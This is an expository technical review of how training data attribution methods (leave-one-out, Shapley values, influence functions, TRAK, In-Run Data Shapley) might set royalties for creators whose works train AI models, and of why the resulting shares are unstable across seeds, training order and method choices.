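# Paying Creators by Their Measured Influence on AI Models When the Measurements Are Unstable

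## How a work's influence on a model is estimated

Training data attribution estimates how much particular training material affected an AI model or one of its outputs. Researchers use it mostly to explain and debug models, but it could also help decide what creators are paid when their songs or articles measurably change what a model produces. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, began from the problem of compensating individuals for the data they generate. *Computational Copyright* (2023) applied the idea to royalties for music generators, and *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) applied it to payments for copyright owners generally. The payment formulas differ, but all of them require an attribution score, which is a method's numerical estimate of a work's or creator's influence.

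Companies already sell services built on this idea. *How music AI attribution actually works*, Water & Music's guide for the music trade, lists Musical AI, Sureel and Soundverse among the startups that promise to track influence inside the model. It lists LANDR, Source Audio and Lemonaide among those offering simpler pro-rata splits, which only require counting what each party put into the dataset. Splitting payments by influence requires estimating how the model would have turned out without the work, which nobody observes.

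### Training, seeds and checkpoints

A generative model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets these parameters, starting from random values. At each step, the training program draws a small batch of works, computes a loss (a number that is high when the model predicts those works badly) and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one point during training. The model a company releases is also a checkpoint, normally a late one.

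The parameters' starting values and the order and composition of the batches are chosen at random, and a number called the seed fixes these choices. Training on the same works with a different seed produces a different model, because very many settings of the parameters fit the data about equally well, and where a run ends depends on where it started and what path it took. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) describe a training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models. The dataset determines that distribution but not which model a particular run produces.

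This matters for payment because, as Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, point out, the training data cannot explain differences that come from the seed. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, write the point as a sum. Let $f$ be some behaviour of the model after training on a given dataset, $\hat f$ an attribution method's prediction of it, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over seeds. Then

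$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(f - \mathbb{E}[f])^2\big].$$

A better method shrinks the first term on the right. The second term is the variance from training, which remains however good the method is. Ilyas and Engstrom remove it by changing what is estimated. They hold the seed fixed and estimate how one specific model would have behaved if trained on different data, whereas earlier work could only describe the average over retrainings.

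### Leaving one work out

*On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) lists three components of any attribution: the model behaviour to explain, the entities to credit, and the measure of influence. Someone has to choose all three before computing a score. The behaviour can concern the model as a whole, such as its accuracy on a test, or one output, such as the probability the model gives to a particular song it has just generated. A work can matter a good deal to the model while having little to do with a given output. *What's a Credit Worth?* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) credits whole catalogues, each made up of all the works of one payee, because licences and payments cover catalogues.

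The usual measure is counterfactual influence, the change in the model's behaviour had the material been absent or carried a different weight. For a work or catalogue $i$ in a dataset $D$,

$$\text{Inf}(i) = m\big(\theta(D)\big) - m\big(\theta(D \setminus i)\big),$$

where $\theta(D)$ stands for the parameters that training on $D$ produces, $D \setminus i$ is the dataset without $i$, and $m$ is the chosen measurement. If $m$ is a quality score, a positive result means that $i$ helped. Leave-one-out is the literal version of this: retrain without $i$, then compare the two models.

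Leave-one-out is easy to explain to a musician or a judge, but ten thousand payees require ten thousand extra training runs. *Concept Influence* (2026) describes leave-one-out and its relatives as requiring a prohibitive amount of computation even for small models. Both terms in the formula also depend on the seed. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) therefore treats the score as a random variable with a mean and a variance. In the small image classifiers it tested, the noise often exceeded the influence. The approximate methods have the same problem. In one comparison in *f-INE* (2025), the same training example received a high score when it came early in the run and a much lower one when it came late.

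Researchers who test attribution methods have partly worked around this by removing many items at once. In *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, for instance, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) delete the highest-scoring tenth of a music model's training segments, retrain the model, and compare it with one that lost a random tenth. This can show that the top-scoring segments together influence the model more than random ones do, but it provides little evidence of how much payment any one segment deserves.

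### The Shapley value, and an example with three creators

Leave-one-out measures what a creator adds to everybody else's work combined. If somebody else supplied nearly the same material, that is close to nothing. Ghorbani and Zou therefore reject it as a basis for fair valuation and turn to the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing what a group has earned together. Let $V(S)$ be the score of a model trained only on the contributors in the set $S$; the rule that produces this score is the utility function. With $n$ contributors, the Shapley value of contributor $i$ is

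$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}.$$

Suppose the contributors join one at a time and a model is trained after each arrival. The Shapley value of contributor $i$ is how much the score rises when $i$ joins, averaged over all possible orders.

Ghorbani and Zou derive the formula, up to the constant in front, from three conditions. A contributor who never changes the score gets zero. Two contributors who always add the same amount get the same value. If the performance score is a sum of separate scores, a contributor's value is the sum of their values for each. If the constant is $1/n$ and an empty dataset scores zero, the values also add up to the full model's score, which is convenient for dividing money.

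The Shapley value and leave-one-out are both semivalues, which are weighted averages of the value a contributor adds. Leave-one-out puts all the weight on the case where everyone else has already joined. The Banzhaf value weights every possible set of other contributors equally. Semivalues other than the Shapley value need not sum to the total. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that one variant, Beta Shapley, drops this requirement to cope better with noisy data. A payment scheme built on such a variant has to rescale the values before paying contributors.

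In an example with three creators, A and B make near-duplicate work and C makes distinct work. A model trained on A's work alone, or B's alone, scores 60. Training on both still gives 60, because the second copy adds nothing new. A model trained on C's work alone scores 30, and one trained on C's work plus A's, B's or both scores 90.

Under leave-one-out, dropping A leaves the score at 90, so A's influence is 0. The same is true of B. Dropping C lowers the score from 90 to 60, so C's influence is 30. Since no one else has a positive influence, C's share is 100%.

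For the Shapley value there are six orders to go through:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| Average | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Each creator gets a third. This example involves no noise, random seed or approximation. The two rules are applied to the same facts about the models but give completely different results for who should be paid.

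The leave-one-out figure is useful to a company deciding whether to renew A's licence, because it correctly implies that the company can do without A as long as B stays. It looks much worse as a rule for sharing revenue. The material that A and B both supplied accounts for 60 of the 90 points but earns nothing, because each of them makes the other redundant. The result also depends heavily on who counts as one payee. If a label signs both A and B and licenses them as a single catalogue, removing that catalogue lowers the score from 90 to 30, so the label's leave-one-out share rises from nothing to two thirds. The Shapley value gives the pair 60 of the 90 points with or without the merger. Overlap like that between A and B is not unusual in music, and Zhang and colleagues build it into their model of the market, where two creators with similar styles add less value together than two with distinct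 styles.

A score can also be negative, meaning that the work made the model worse. When Ghorbani and Zou valued the patient data of 22 British health centres for predicting colon cancer, the Nottingham centre scored clearly below zero, perhaps because its patients did not show the usual link between age and diagnosis. A payment scheme is unlikely to charge creators for negative scores, so it needs another rule for handling them. Setting them to zero changes everyone else's share.

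### The pool and the shares

The 90 points in the example are not money. What a creator receives under a pooled scheme is

$$\text{payment}_i = \text{share}_i \times \text{pool},$$

and the two factors come from different places. A contract, a tariff or a statute sets the pool, for example as a percentage of the developer's revenue. Attribution can at most supply the shares. With a pool of \$1 million, leave-one-out pays C the whole million and the Shapley value pays each creator about \$333,000, while the developer's bill is the same. An error in the shares takes money from one creator and hands it to another. An error in the pool leaves all of them underpaid or overpaid together, and no improvement in attribution will correct it.

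An error in one work's score can also change the others' shares, because each share is a score divided by the total of all scores. Suppose that, under leave-one-out, the run without A comes out at 85 instead of 90 only because of its seed. A's score is now 5 and C's is still 30. A receives about \$143,000 because of this error, and C loses the same amount even though its own score was measured correctly.

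### Estimates without retraining

Computing the exact Shapley value requires a model for every subset of contributors. Three contributors have eight subsets, including the empty one, and a hundred have about $10^{30}$. Ghorbani and Zou sample random orders of contributors instead of enumerating them all, and stop partway through an order once adding more contributors barely changes the score, but each step still involves training a model. For large models, practical methods try to use the trained model to predict the result of retraining.

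The classical tool is the influence function, which statisticians developed long before deep learning. It replaces the choice between including and excluding a work with a continuous weight, and computes how the trained model would respond to a tiny change in that weight. In the notation of Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, the influence of a training item $z_i$ on a measurement $f$ is

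$$\mathcal{I}_f(z_i) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta L(z_i, \theta).$$

The rightmost term, $\nabla_\theta L(z_i,\theta)$, is the gradient of the loss on the item. It measures how sensitive that loss is to each parameter, which shows the direction in which training on the item pushes the model. The Hessian, $H$, measures how sharply the total training loss curves as the parameters change. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of $H$ gives the change in the parameters, which is larger in directions where the loss is flat. Multiplying by the gradient of $f$ then gives the resulting change in the behaviour of interest. Multiplying this result by $-1/N$, where $N$ is the number of training items, predicts the effect of removing the item.

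If $f$ is the loss on some output, a positive value means that giving the item more weight makes the model worse at that output (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025, *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*). A royalty system would have to flip the sign.

The Hessian has one row and one column per parameter, so for the 52-billion-parameter language model that Grosse and colleagues studied, it would have more than $10^{21}$ entries. To make the inversion feasible, they used EK-FAC, which treats the layers separately, approximates each layer's curvature by combining two much smaller matrices, and then corrects the scale along each direction.

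TRAK instead treats the trained model as if it were linear in its parameters. It compresses the gradients by random projection and applies a known approximation for leave-one-out in logistic regression, a simple statistical model. It averages over several trained models to reduce the effect of the random seed, then shrinks the scores, setting small ones to zero.

EK-FAC and TRAK are both meant to estimate a causal effect, namely what would change if the training data changed. The derivation of the influence function assumes that training has reached a single best setting of the parameters. Large networks have no such setting, and developers do not train them long enough to reach one anyway. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions match real retraining poorly in neural networks. They say the calculation instead approximates the response of a modified problem in which the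 parameters must stay close to their current values, a constraint that does not apply when a model is retrained from scratch.

Ilyas and Engstrom's MAGIC avoids the approximation by differentiating through the entire training run. This gives the exact influence function for one run with one seed, provided the training procedure responds smoothly to small changes in the weights. Each output that someone wants to attribute requires roughly another training run, and a commercial music generator produces a great many outputs.

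### Similarity search

Similarity search takes far less computation. A program converts each training work and each output into a list of numbers called an embedding, then ranks the works by how close their embeddings are to the output's. *ARIA* (2026) observes that this ranking reflects whichever musical aspects the encoder captures, such as melody or timbre. For text, the search can look for exact wording instead. *OLMoTrace* (2025) finds verbatim matches between a language model's answer and trillions of words of training text in 4.5 seconds on average.

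These methods do not estimate whether a document caused an output. A phrase that matches one document word for word may occur in a thousand others, in which case deleting that document would change nothing. In the three-creator example, a similarity ranking would put both creators at the top for an output in the style of A and B, while leave-one-out gives them zero. Han and colleagues cite earlier work on music generation in which some training pieces that resembled an output had a negative influence on it.

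In *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the music AI company Neutune, trace an output mainly to its inputs rather than to the training set. Their generator works from recordings that the user supplies when generating, and it logs them. They then swap one recording for another to check that the output changes accordingly. This establishes that an input affects the output, but a claim for payment over training concerns the works the generator was trained on, which the log does not cover. For those works, Kim and colleagues add a separate audit in which they search the training set with each generated part and have listeners judge the closest matches. They found few reproductions of works missing from the log. Such a search can catch copying, but it cannot by itself establish how a training work influenced an output.

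### Credit and payment

How accurate an estimate must be depends on its use. A list of credits needs to put the right people first, but their scores can be wrong by a factor of ten. The music study that Han and colleagues cite is encouraging because similarity and influence agreed on the most influential pieces, though they aligned poorly on average. A similarity search, which takes little compute, might therefore be enough for a credits page.

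Payment needs calibration, meaning scores of the right size and sign. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 put three creators in the same order as scores of 100, 10 and 1, but the top creator's share is 50% in one case and 90% in the other. Zhang and colleagues measure this with what they call informativeness, the slope of true contribution on measured score:

$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{\text{Cov}(\hat a, a^*)}{\text{Var}(\hat a)},$$

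where $\hat a$ is a catalogue's measured score and $a^*$ its true contribution. Under ordinary measurement error it runs from 0, for pure noise, to 1. If the noise varies as much as the true contributions do, it is one half. A value below 0 or above 1 is a warning that the scores have the wrong sign or scale.

An attribution method could pass the standard test, Park and colleagues' linear datamodeling score, perfectly and still divide the money wrongly. Researchers train models on random subsets of the data, add up the attribution scores of the items in each subset to predict how each model will behave, and compute the rank correlation between predictions and results. Because all the subsets are the same size, adding a constant to every score raises every prediction equally and leaves the correlation unchanged, but it changes the creators' shares. Two creators with scores of 60 and 30 would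 split a pool 67 to 33, but with 100 added to each score, they would split it 55 to 45.

In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) distinguish recovering the influence scores themselves from predicting how models rank after training data is removed. They regard the first as the right objective for valuing data, show that the two goals call for different measurements, and give a separate algorithm for each. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), which offers a faster estimator, includes an ethics statement urging caution in using such estimates to allocate compensation.

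A creator's share can change even when the works, the training set and the pool stay the same. It can change with the seed, because another run on the same data produces a different model, and with the checkpoint, because gradients differ between saved copies. It can also change with the method, which includes both the definition of influence and the approximation used to compute it. Averaging reduces the variation from seeds and checkpoints but requires more computing. Park and colleagues average over separately trained models, or over checkpoints of one run when training several models would require too much computing. Averaging does not help with differences in method, because the average of a leave-one-out share and a Shapley share does not measure influence under either definition.

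## Proposed formulas for influence-based royalties

Three papers from 2023 and 2024 set out the main ways to turn attribution scores into royalties. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* divides the price of each output among copyright owners according to their Shapley values. *Computational Copyright* adapts the royalty systems of Spotify and YouTube to generated music. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) adds up contributions while a model trains, so the scores apply to that model rather than to an average over possible models.

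### The Shapley Royalty Share

Suppose a user pays a dollar for a generated picture $x$. To divide the dollar, *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* compares models trained on different sets of owners. A set $S$ has a high utility if a model trained on its works would have been likely to produce the same picture:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p_S(x \mid Q)}{p_\emptyset(x \mid Q)}\right].$$

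Here $Q$ is the user's prompt, $p_S(x \mid Q)$ is the probability that the model trained on the works in $S$ produces $x$, and $p_\emptyset$ is the same probability for a model trained only on public-domain material. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the randomness of training. Each owner's Shapley value $\phi_i$ follows from this utility, and the owner's Shapley Royalty Share is

$$\text{share}_i = \frac{\max(\phi_i, 0)}{\sum_j \max(\phi_j, 0)}.$$

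The logarithm is a familiar choice because most generative models are trained to raise the log-likelihood of their data, but it also affects how royalties are divided. Suppose A's works make a picture 10 times as likely, B's make it 1,000 times as likely, and both together make it 10,000 times as likely. With the logarithm, the Shapley value gives A 25% and B 75%. If the utility is instead the increase in probability, A gets 45% and B gets 55%. The proposal describes log-likelihood as only a surrogate for the revenue each set of owners would have generated, which nobody knows.

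When the estimates are noisy, setting negative values to zero overpays owners whose works have no influence. Such an owner should score zero, but if the errors are symmetric, the estimate comes out positive half the time, and the owner is paid for those errors without losing anything for the negative ones. Averaging over seeds before removing the negatives reduces this overpayment, but averaging the finished shares over many outputs does not.

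The developer also needs a share. The proposal would add the developer to the game as a player, and no set of owners would have any value without the developer. In the earlier example with creators A, B and C, the developer would receive 55 of the 90 points, or 61%.

The expectation over training makes the formula computationally demanding. Four owners form $2^4 = 16$ sets, each of which needs its own model. Training each model with ten seeds takes 160 runs and still leaves about a third of the noise of a single run. Ten owners would need 1,024 models, or 10,240 with ten seeds each. The proposal would calculate shares for only a sample of transactions, but this saves little because most of the computation goes into training the models, which can then score every output. It recommends the scheme mainly for a few large owners and warns that the shares of very small ones could be noisy.

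According to a footnote in the proposal, training randomness has minimal effect on the Shapley values of whole catalogues. This is plausible for large catalogues, because random effects on individual works partly cancel out. But the proposal includes no experiment that repeats training with new seeds and compares the shares.

Its experiments test whether the money goes to the expected owners. In one, the owners were Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt. The researchers fine-tuned an image model on every combination of the four artists' work and calculated shares for original paintings and for generated ones in each artist's style, averaging over 20 pictures. The largest share went to the artist whose style matched the picture. A test with the logos of Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google gave the same pattern. In a test with text, the owners were five collections, including medical abstracts,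 Wikipedia and proceedings of the European Parliament. For a medical abstract, the medical collection scored highest, and the parliamentary proceedings, much of which was not in English, scored below zero.

These results support the ranking of owners more than the size of their shares, since there was no independent figure for what Van Gogh's share should have been. The base model in the painting test was also a version of Stable Diffusion, which had already trained on a huge set of web images. Although the researchers kept the four artists out of the art collection used for the base model, those web images very probably included Van Goghs. The test therefore probably measured what the paintings added to a model that had already trained on some of them.

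Another experiment used prompts for Coca-Cola and DHL logos, which none of the four brands had supplied. The four brands' shares were nearly equal, and the proposal presents this as a success because no brand received a disproportionate amount. But the shares always add up to 100%, so owners who contributed almost nothing would still split the whole payment. A scheme could avoid this by reducing the payment when the total utility is small.

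Later work has changed the contributors and the utility function. *AME* (2026) applies the Shapley value to training images, base models and fine-tuning together, and replaces log-likelihood with a measure of similarity in style and concept. *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) pays the sources that a search engine retrieves when it writes an answer. Its utility function keeps the computation manageable even with many documents. Leaving out a retrieved page requires no retraining, so the training seed does not affect the comparison.

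### Royalties for generated music

*Computational Copyright*, whose current version calls its mechanism Generative Content ID, starts from existing music royalties. Spotify pools its subscription and advertising revenue and pays for each track according to its share of all streams. Assigning revenue is harder on YouTube because the music is inside videos that other people upload. YouTube's Content ID system recognises the recording and sends the video's revenue to the music's owner.

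The proposal treats a generated song like one of those videos, with the training pieces in place of the background music. If $c_x$ is song $x$'s share of all listening on the platform and $s_{i,x}$ is training piece $i$'s share of the credit for that song, then

$$\text{payment}_i = \text{pool} \times \sum_x c_x \, s_{i,x}.$$

A piece with 20% of the credit for a song that draws 1% of the listening would earn 0.2% of the pool from that song. The platform already has the listening data, $c_x$. It cannot determine the credit, $s_{i,x}$, by recognising recordings, because a generated song need not contain any passage from the works that influenced it.

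A piece's attribution score is the change in the song's log-likelihood when that piece is left out of the training data. Log-likelihoods add up over the notes of a song, so if a customer uses only eight bars, the piece's influence on them is the sum of its influences on the notes in them. To avoid retraining for every piece, the proposal estimates the scores with TRAK or with LoGra, a version of the influence function that compresses gradients with less computation.

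It then considers three ways of paying the $K$ highest-scoring pieces for each song. Suppose the top three pieces score 6, 3 and 1:

| Payout rule | Highest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Proportional to score | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Weighted by rank (1, 1/2, 1/3) | 55% | 27% | 18% |

To test the scores, the researchers trained one music model on 5,000 piano excerpts and another on 28,000 excerpts transcribed from pop songs. They then removed random groups of excerpts, retrained, and measured the rank correlation between the actual change in the log-likelihood of generated music and the change the scores predicted. The correlation was 0.30 for TRAK and 0.35 for LoGra on the piano music, and 0.37 and 0.41 on the pop songs. Three automatic measures of musical similarity, tested on the pop songs, reached at most 0.07.

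The proposal concludes that the estimates are a viable substitute for retraining. They are clearly better than similarity, but a rank correlation of 0.41 is low for dividing money, because it means the predicted ranks account for only about 17% of the variation in the actual ranks. The test also covers groups of excerpts, whereas the formula sets payments for single excerpts. Seed noise in the retrained models may explain part of the mismatch between predicted and actual ranks.

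A separate removal test gives more reason to prefer attribution scores to similarity. The researchers deleted excerpts that had high attribution scores but sounded unlike a generated sample, then retrained the model. It predicted that sample less well than it did after random deletions, and a royalty based on similarity would have missed those excerpts.

The researchers also simulated the payouts for 500 generated pieces. The share of royalties going to the best-paid 1% of the 28,000 excerpts depended heavily on $K$:

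| Payout rule | K = 1 | K = 10 | K = 100 | K = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 59.6% | 13.0% | 4.3% | 2.6% |
| Proportional to score | 59.6% | 14.7% | 5.1% | 3.2% |
| Weighted by rank | 59.6% | 22.7% | 13.7% | 10.8% |

*Computational Copyright* describes $K$ and the payout rule as ways to adjust inequality. However, much of the change in inequality with $K$ would appear even if the scores were meaningless. The proposal measures inequality by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone earns the same and close to 1 if a few earn everything. Under an equal split, it was 0.98, 0.86, 0.47 and 0.26 for the four values of $K$. Choosing the $K$ winners for each song by lottery would give about 0.98, 0.85, 0.41 and 0.19. With $K = 1$, there are only 500 payments for 28,000 excerpts, so nearly all excerpts earn nothing however good the scores are. A large $K$ would spread the money widely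 even under a lottery, so an even distribution is not evidence that the right people are being paid.

### Adding up contributions within one run

Wang and colleagues avoid retraining by valuing each small training step separately. At step $t$, the batch of works $B_t$ changes the parameters from $w_t$ to

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t \sum_{z \in B_t} \nabla \ell(w_t, z),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $\eta_t$, the learning rate, controls the size of the step. Let $y$ be the text or song to attribute. The utility of a subset $S$ of the batch is the amount by which the loss on $y$ would have fallen in this step if only the works in $S$ had taken part. For a small step, this is approximately

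$$\eta_t \sum_{z \in S} \nabla \ell(w_t, y) \cdot \nabla \ell(w_t, z).$$

Each work adds its own term to this sum, whichever other works are in $S$. Its Shapley value for the step is therefore just that term, and there is no need to go through the subsets. Shapley values of separate utilities also add up, so a work's In-Run Data Shapley value is the total over the steps in which it appeared:

$$\phi_z \approx \sum_{t:\, z \in B_t} \eta_t \, \nabla \ell(w_t, y) \cdot \nabla \ell(w_t, z).$$

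A work earns credit when its gradient points in the same direction as the gradient for $y$, because training on it then also improves the model's prediction of $y$. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, the work loses credit. A more exact version includes the interaction between works in the same batch, so near-duplicates share the credit. The simple version adds almost nothing to training time, and the more exact one roughly doubles it.

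Wang and colleagues tried the method on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, which they trained on the Pile, a large public text collection, with the copyrighted parts removed. They picked passages from the training data, had GPT-4 rewrite them to varying degrees, and checked how highly each original ranked among about 320,000 training passages. They compared the results with an influence function and with BM25, a standard search method based on shared words. Lower ranks are better:

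| Text to attribute | In-Run Data Shapley (more exact version) | Influence function | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the original passage | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 32 | 39.3 | 1.6 |
| New text on a similar topic | 141.6 | 292 | 20,917 |

In one case the original was a Wikipedia passage about a band recruiting new members, and the new text was a story about a classical violinist who discovers jazz. The two shared almost no wording, but the originals of such texts still ranked in the top 0.05% on average. The researchers conclude that training data can deserve compensation even when the output does not resemble it. The ranks suggest an influence beyond copying, but they do not establish how much the passage should earn, and about 140 others ranked above it. The researchers also did not remove the passage and retrain the model to confirm that it mattered.

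The method is hard to use for royalties because it requires $y$ during training, and a customer's song does not exist until the model is finished. Wang and colleagues suggest saving checkpoints and using them to approximate the values afterwards. A payment would then depend partly on which checkpoints the developer kept.

### The case for valuing only the deployed run

The Shapley Royalty Share averages over training runs, so it gives the same result for every model that the training procedure could have produced. Wang and colleagues object that in most practical situations, people want to know what each work contributed to the model that was trained and deployed. This principle is appealing for royalties because customers pay for the output of one model, and a work that would have mattered only under another seed did not help to earn that money. *f-INE* aims for estimates that hold across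 runs but accepts that some applications call for valuing one specific run. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) also separates attribution for a single run from averages over all possible runs.

Scores for a single training run don't vary between seeds, because they apply only to the run with that seed. An auditor with the full training log could repeat the calculation and get the same payments, apart from small numerical differences, but the payments would still depend partly on chance.

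Training order can change how royalties are split, even between identical works. In a model with one parameter $w$, two creators supply identical works, and the loss on each work and on the output is $(w-1)^2/2$. Training starts at $w = 0$ and takes one step on each work with a learning rate of 0.5. The first step moves $w$ to 0.5 and reduces the loss from 0.5 to 0.125. The second moves $w$ to 0.75 and reduces the loss to about 0.031. The more exact version of In-Run Data Shapley credits the works with these reductions, 0.375 and 0.094, so the creator whose work came first gets 80% of the money. Reversing the order would give the other creator 80%, and averaging over both orders would give each of them half.

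Wang and colleagues acknowledge that contributions depend on the order of the training data, and they found that works used later contributed less. For a catalogue of thousands of works scattered at random through a long training run, much of this effect would cancel out. But if the developer deliberately saved one kind of material for the end, as many do, the effect would not cancel out and the schedule would affect the catalogue's share.

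Even within a fixed training run, a work's influence depends on how it is measured. In *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) measure it by removing the work from the step where it appeared, keeping the rest of the run the same, and comparing the final models. In the one-parameter example, removing either work leaves $w$ at 0.5, so the two creators would split the money equally instead of 80 to 20. When they estimated this measure for a 410-million-parameter language model, material from the very beginning had the most influence, material from the long middle had little, and influence rose again towards the end. Late material therefore earns little if the formula pays for progress at each step, but more if it pays for the effect on the finished model.

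The calculation can also be wrong for the run it describes. The formula above assumes plain gradient steps (SGD), but Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 with AdamW. This variant of the widely used Adam method rescales each parameter's step according to past gradients. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this mismatch in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*. Within a single Adam run, scores from the SGD formula correlated at 0.84 with the true effects of individual steps, while scores from a corrected formula correlated at over 0.99. Training with the corrected formula runs at about 95% of normal speed, so a royalty scheme would have little reason not to use it.

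The choice of optimizer matters much more when the training run itself changes. Ding and colleagues estimated retraining-based Shapley values for the same data under SGD and under Adam, and the two sets of values had a correlation of only 0.06. They also repeated the paraphrase test with a smaller model and about 1,000 training passages. For ordinary paraphrases, the SGD formula ranked the original 150th on average, and the corrected formula ranked it about 7th. The SGD formula ranked originals much higher in the GPT-2 experiment, but that success may not carry over to other models and datasets.

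The corrected formula's near-perfect score applies only to single steps. An effect on the finished model passes through every later step, and estimates of it are less reliable. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared such estimates with exact reruns that left one item out of one step. Rank correlations ranged from 0.015 to 0.72 for a method that assumed SGD, and from 0.09 to 0.84 for one that followed AdamW. Accuracy was generally worse at higher learning rates. On a one-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama, the AdamW method's correlation was 0.28 at the highest learning rate and 0.67 at the lowest. Estimation error can therefore be large even when the seed, the data order and everything else about the run stay fixed.

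### What the scores have to get right

The Shapley Royalty Share needs calibrated scores, including a score close to zero for an owner with no influence. The log-likelihood also has to track the money each set of owners would have brought in.

For generated music, how accurate the influence scores must be depends on the payout rule. A proportional split requires calibrated scores. A rank-weighted split requires only the correct order, but swapping the top two pieces doubles one payment and halves the other. An equal split among the top ten requires only the correct ten pieces, but a small error can still be costly because the tenth piece gets 10% of the song's royalties and the eleventh gets nothing.

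In-Run Data Shapley needs a formula that matches the training method and records good enough to score outputs created after training. If payments are proportional to the values, the values must also be calibrated. The parties have to accept that a work's place in the training order can affect its price, however good the measurement is. Zhang and colleagues take the noise as given and adjust the contract, recommending royalties for catalogues whose influence a platform can measure precisely and fixed fees for the rest.

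## Theoretical results on whether influence has one correct value

Informativeness, the slope of true contribution on measured score, assumes that each catalogue has one true contribution. The three-creator example cast doubt on this, because leave-one-out and the Shapley value divided the same money differently without any noise. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 show that the problem extends well beyond the choice between those two rules, and that shares can differ even without randomness or approximation error.

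### The three parts of an influence question

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, define influence by three choices. The behaviour $B$ is what someone measures, such as the model's loss on an output. The intervention $\mathcal{P}$ is the change to the data, such as deleting a work or giving it more weight. The training process $\mathcal{T}$ is how the model responds to that change, for example by retraining from scratch or by taking one more training step. Together these form a specification $\mathcal{S} = (B, \mathcal{P}, \mathcal{T})$, and the influence of training item $k$ is the average change in the behaviour:

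$$\text{Inf}_{\mathcal{S}}(k) = \mathbb{E}\big[B(\theta'_k)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[B(\theta)\big],$$

where $\theta$ is the actual model and $\theta'_k$ is the model that results from the intervention on $k$. Leave-one-out is the case of deletion followed by retraining, with the sign reversed.

Two estimates can therefore disagree because of approximation error, in which case at least one is wrong, or because of specification mismatch, in which case they measure different things and both may be right. If a creator's expert and a platform's expert disagree in a royalty dispute but use the same specification, a more exact calculation can in principle show which of them made the error. More computation can't settle the disagreement if their specifications differ.

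The training process can greatly change how much each work is paid. Suppose a model's output depends equally on two parameters, and work A pushes the first twice as hard as work B pushes the second. After one extra training step, A has moved the output twice as far as B and would get 67% of the money. But if many other works in the dataset contain the same information as A, they might hold the first parameter in place ten times as firmly as the second. Training until the loss is as low as possible again would then undo most of A's push, leaving A with a fifth of B's effect and 17% of the money. The classical influence function uses the inverse Hessian to make this second calculation.

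### A test with exact rankings

To rule out other explanations, Li and colleagues trained a logistic regression on FashionMNIST, a standard set of small pictures of clothing. The loss of this model has a single lowest point, so the seed doesn't affect where training ends. For each of 1,000 test queries, they ranked 1,000 training pictures by influence, then changed one part of the specification at a time and compared the rankings. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order.

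| Part changed | Rankings compared | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss and soft margin | 1.000 | 100% |
| Behaviour | Loss and hard margin | 0.747 | 87% |
| Behaviour | Loss and logit | 0.408 | 70% |
| Intervention | Removal and very slight upweighting | 0.980 | 99% |
| Intervention | Removal and strong upweighting | 0.771 | 89% |
| Training process | One step and five steps | 0.957 | 98% |
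| Training process | One step and inverse Hessian | 0.043 | 52% |

The logit is the model's raw score for one class of clothing, and the margins compare that score with the scores of the other classes. All of these are common ways to measure how strongly a model supports an answer.

The one-step and inverse-Hessian rankings agree barely more often than two random orders would. The small constant the researchers added to the Hessian to make it easier to invert is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because a large enough constant would make the two rankings identical. A small neural network trained on photographs gave a similar result, with a $\tau$ of 0.058.

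Some specifications still suit royalties better than others. A payment for training concerns what the model would have been like if the work had never been in the dataset. One extra step on a finished model is a poor substitute for that, which is a good reason to reject the one-step measure even though it needs much less compute. Choosing between the loss and the logit is harder. They disagree on 30% of pairs, and neither is obviously fairer to creators.

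Close agreement in rank can also hide differences that matter for payment. Removal and very slight upweighting put 99% of pairs in the same order but gave opposite signs to about 22% of the pictures. A scheme that sets negative scores to zero would pay a different group of people depending on which method it used.

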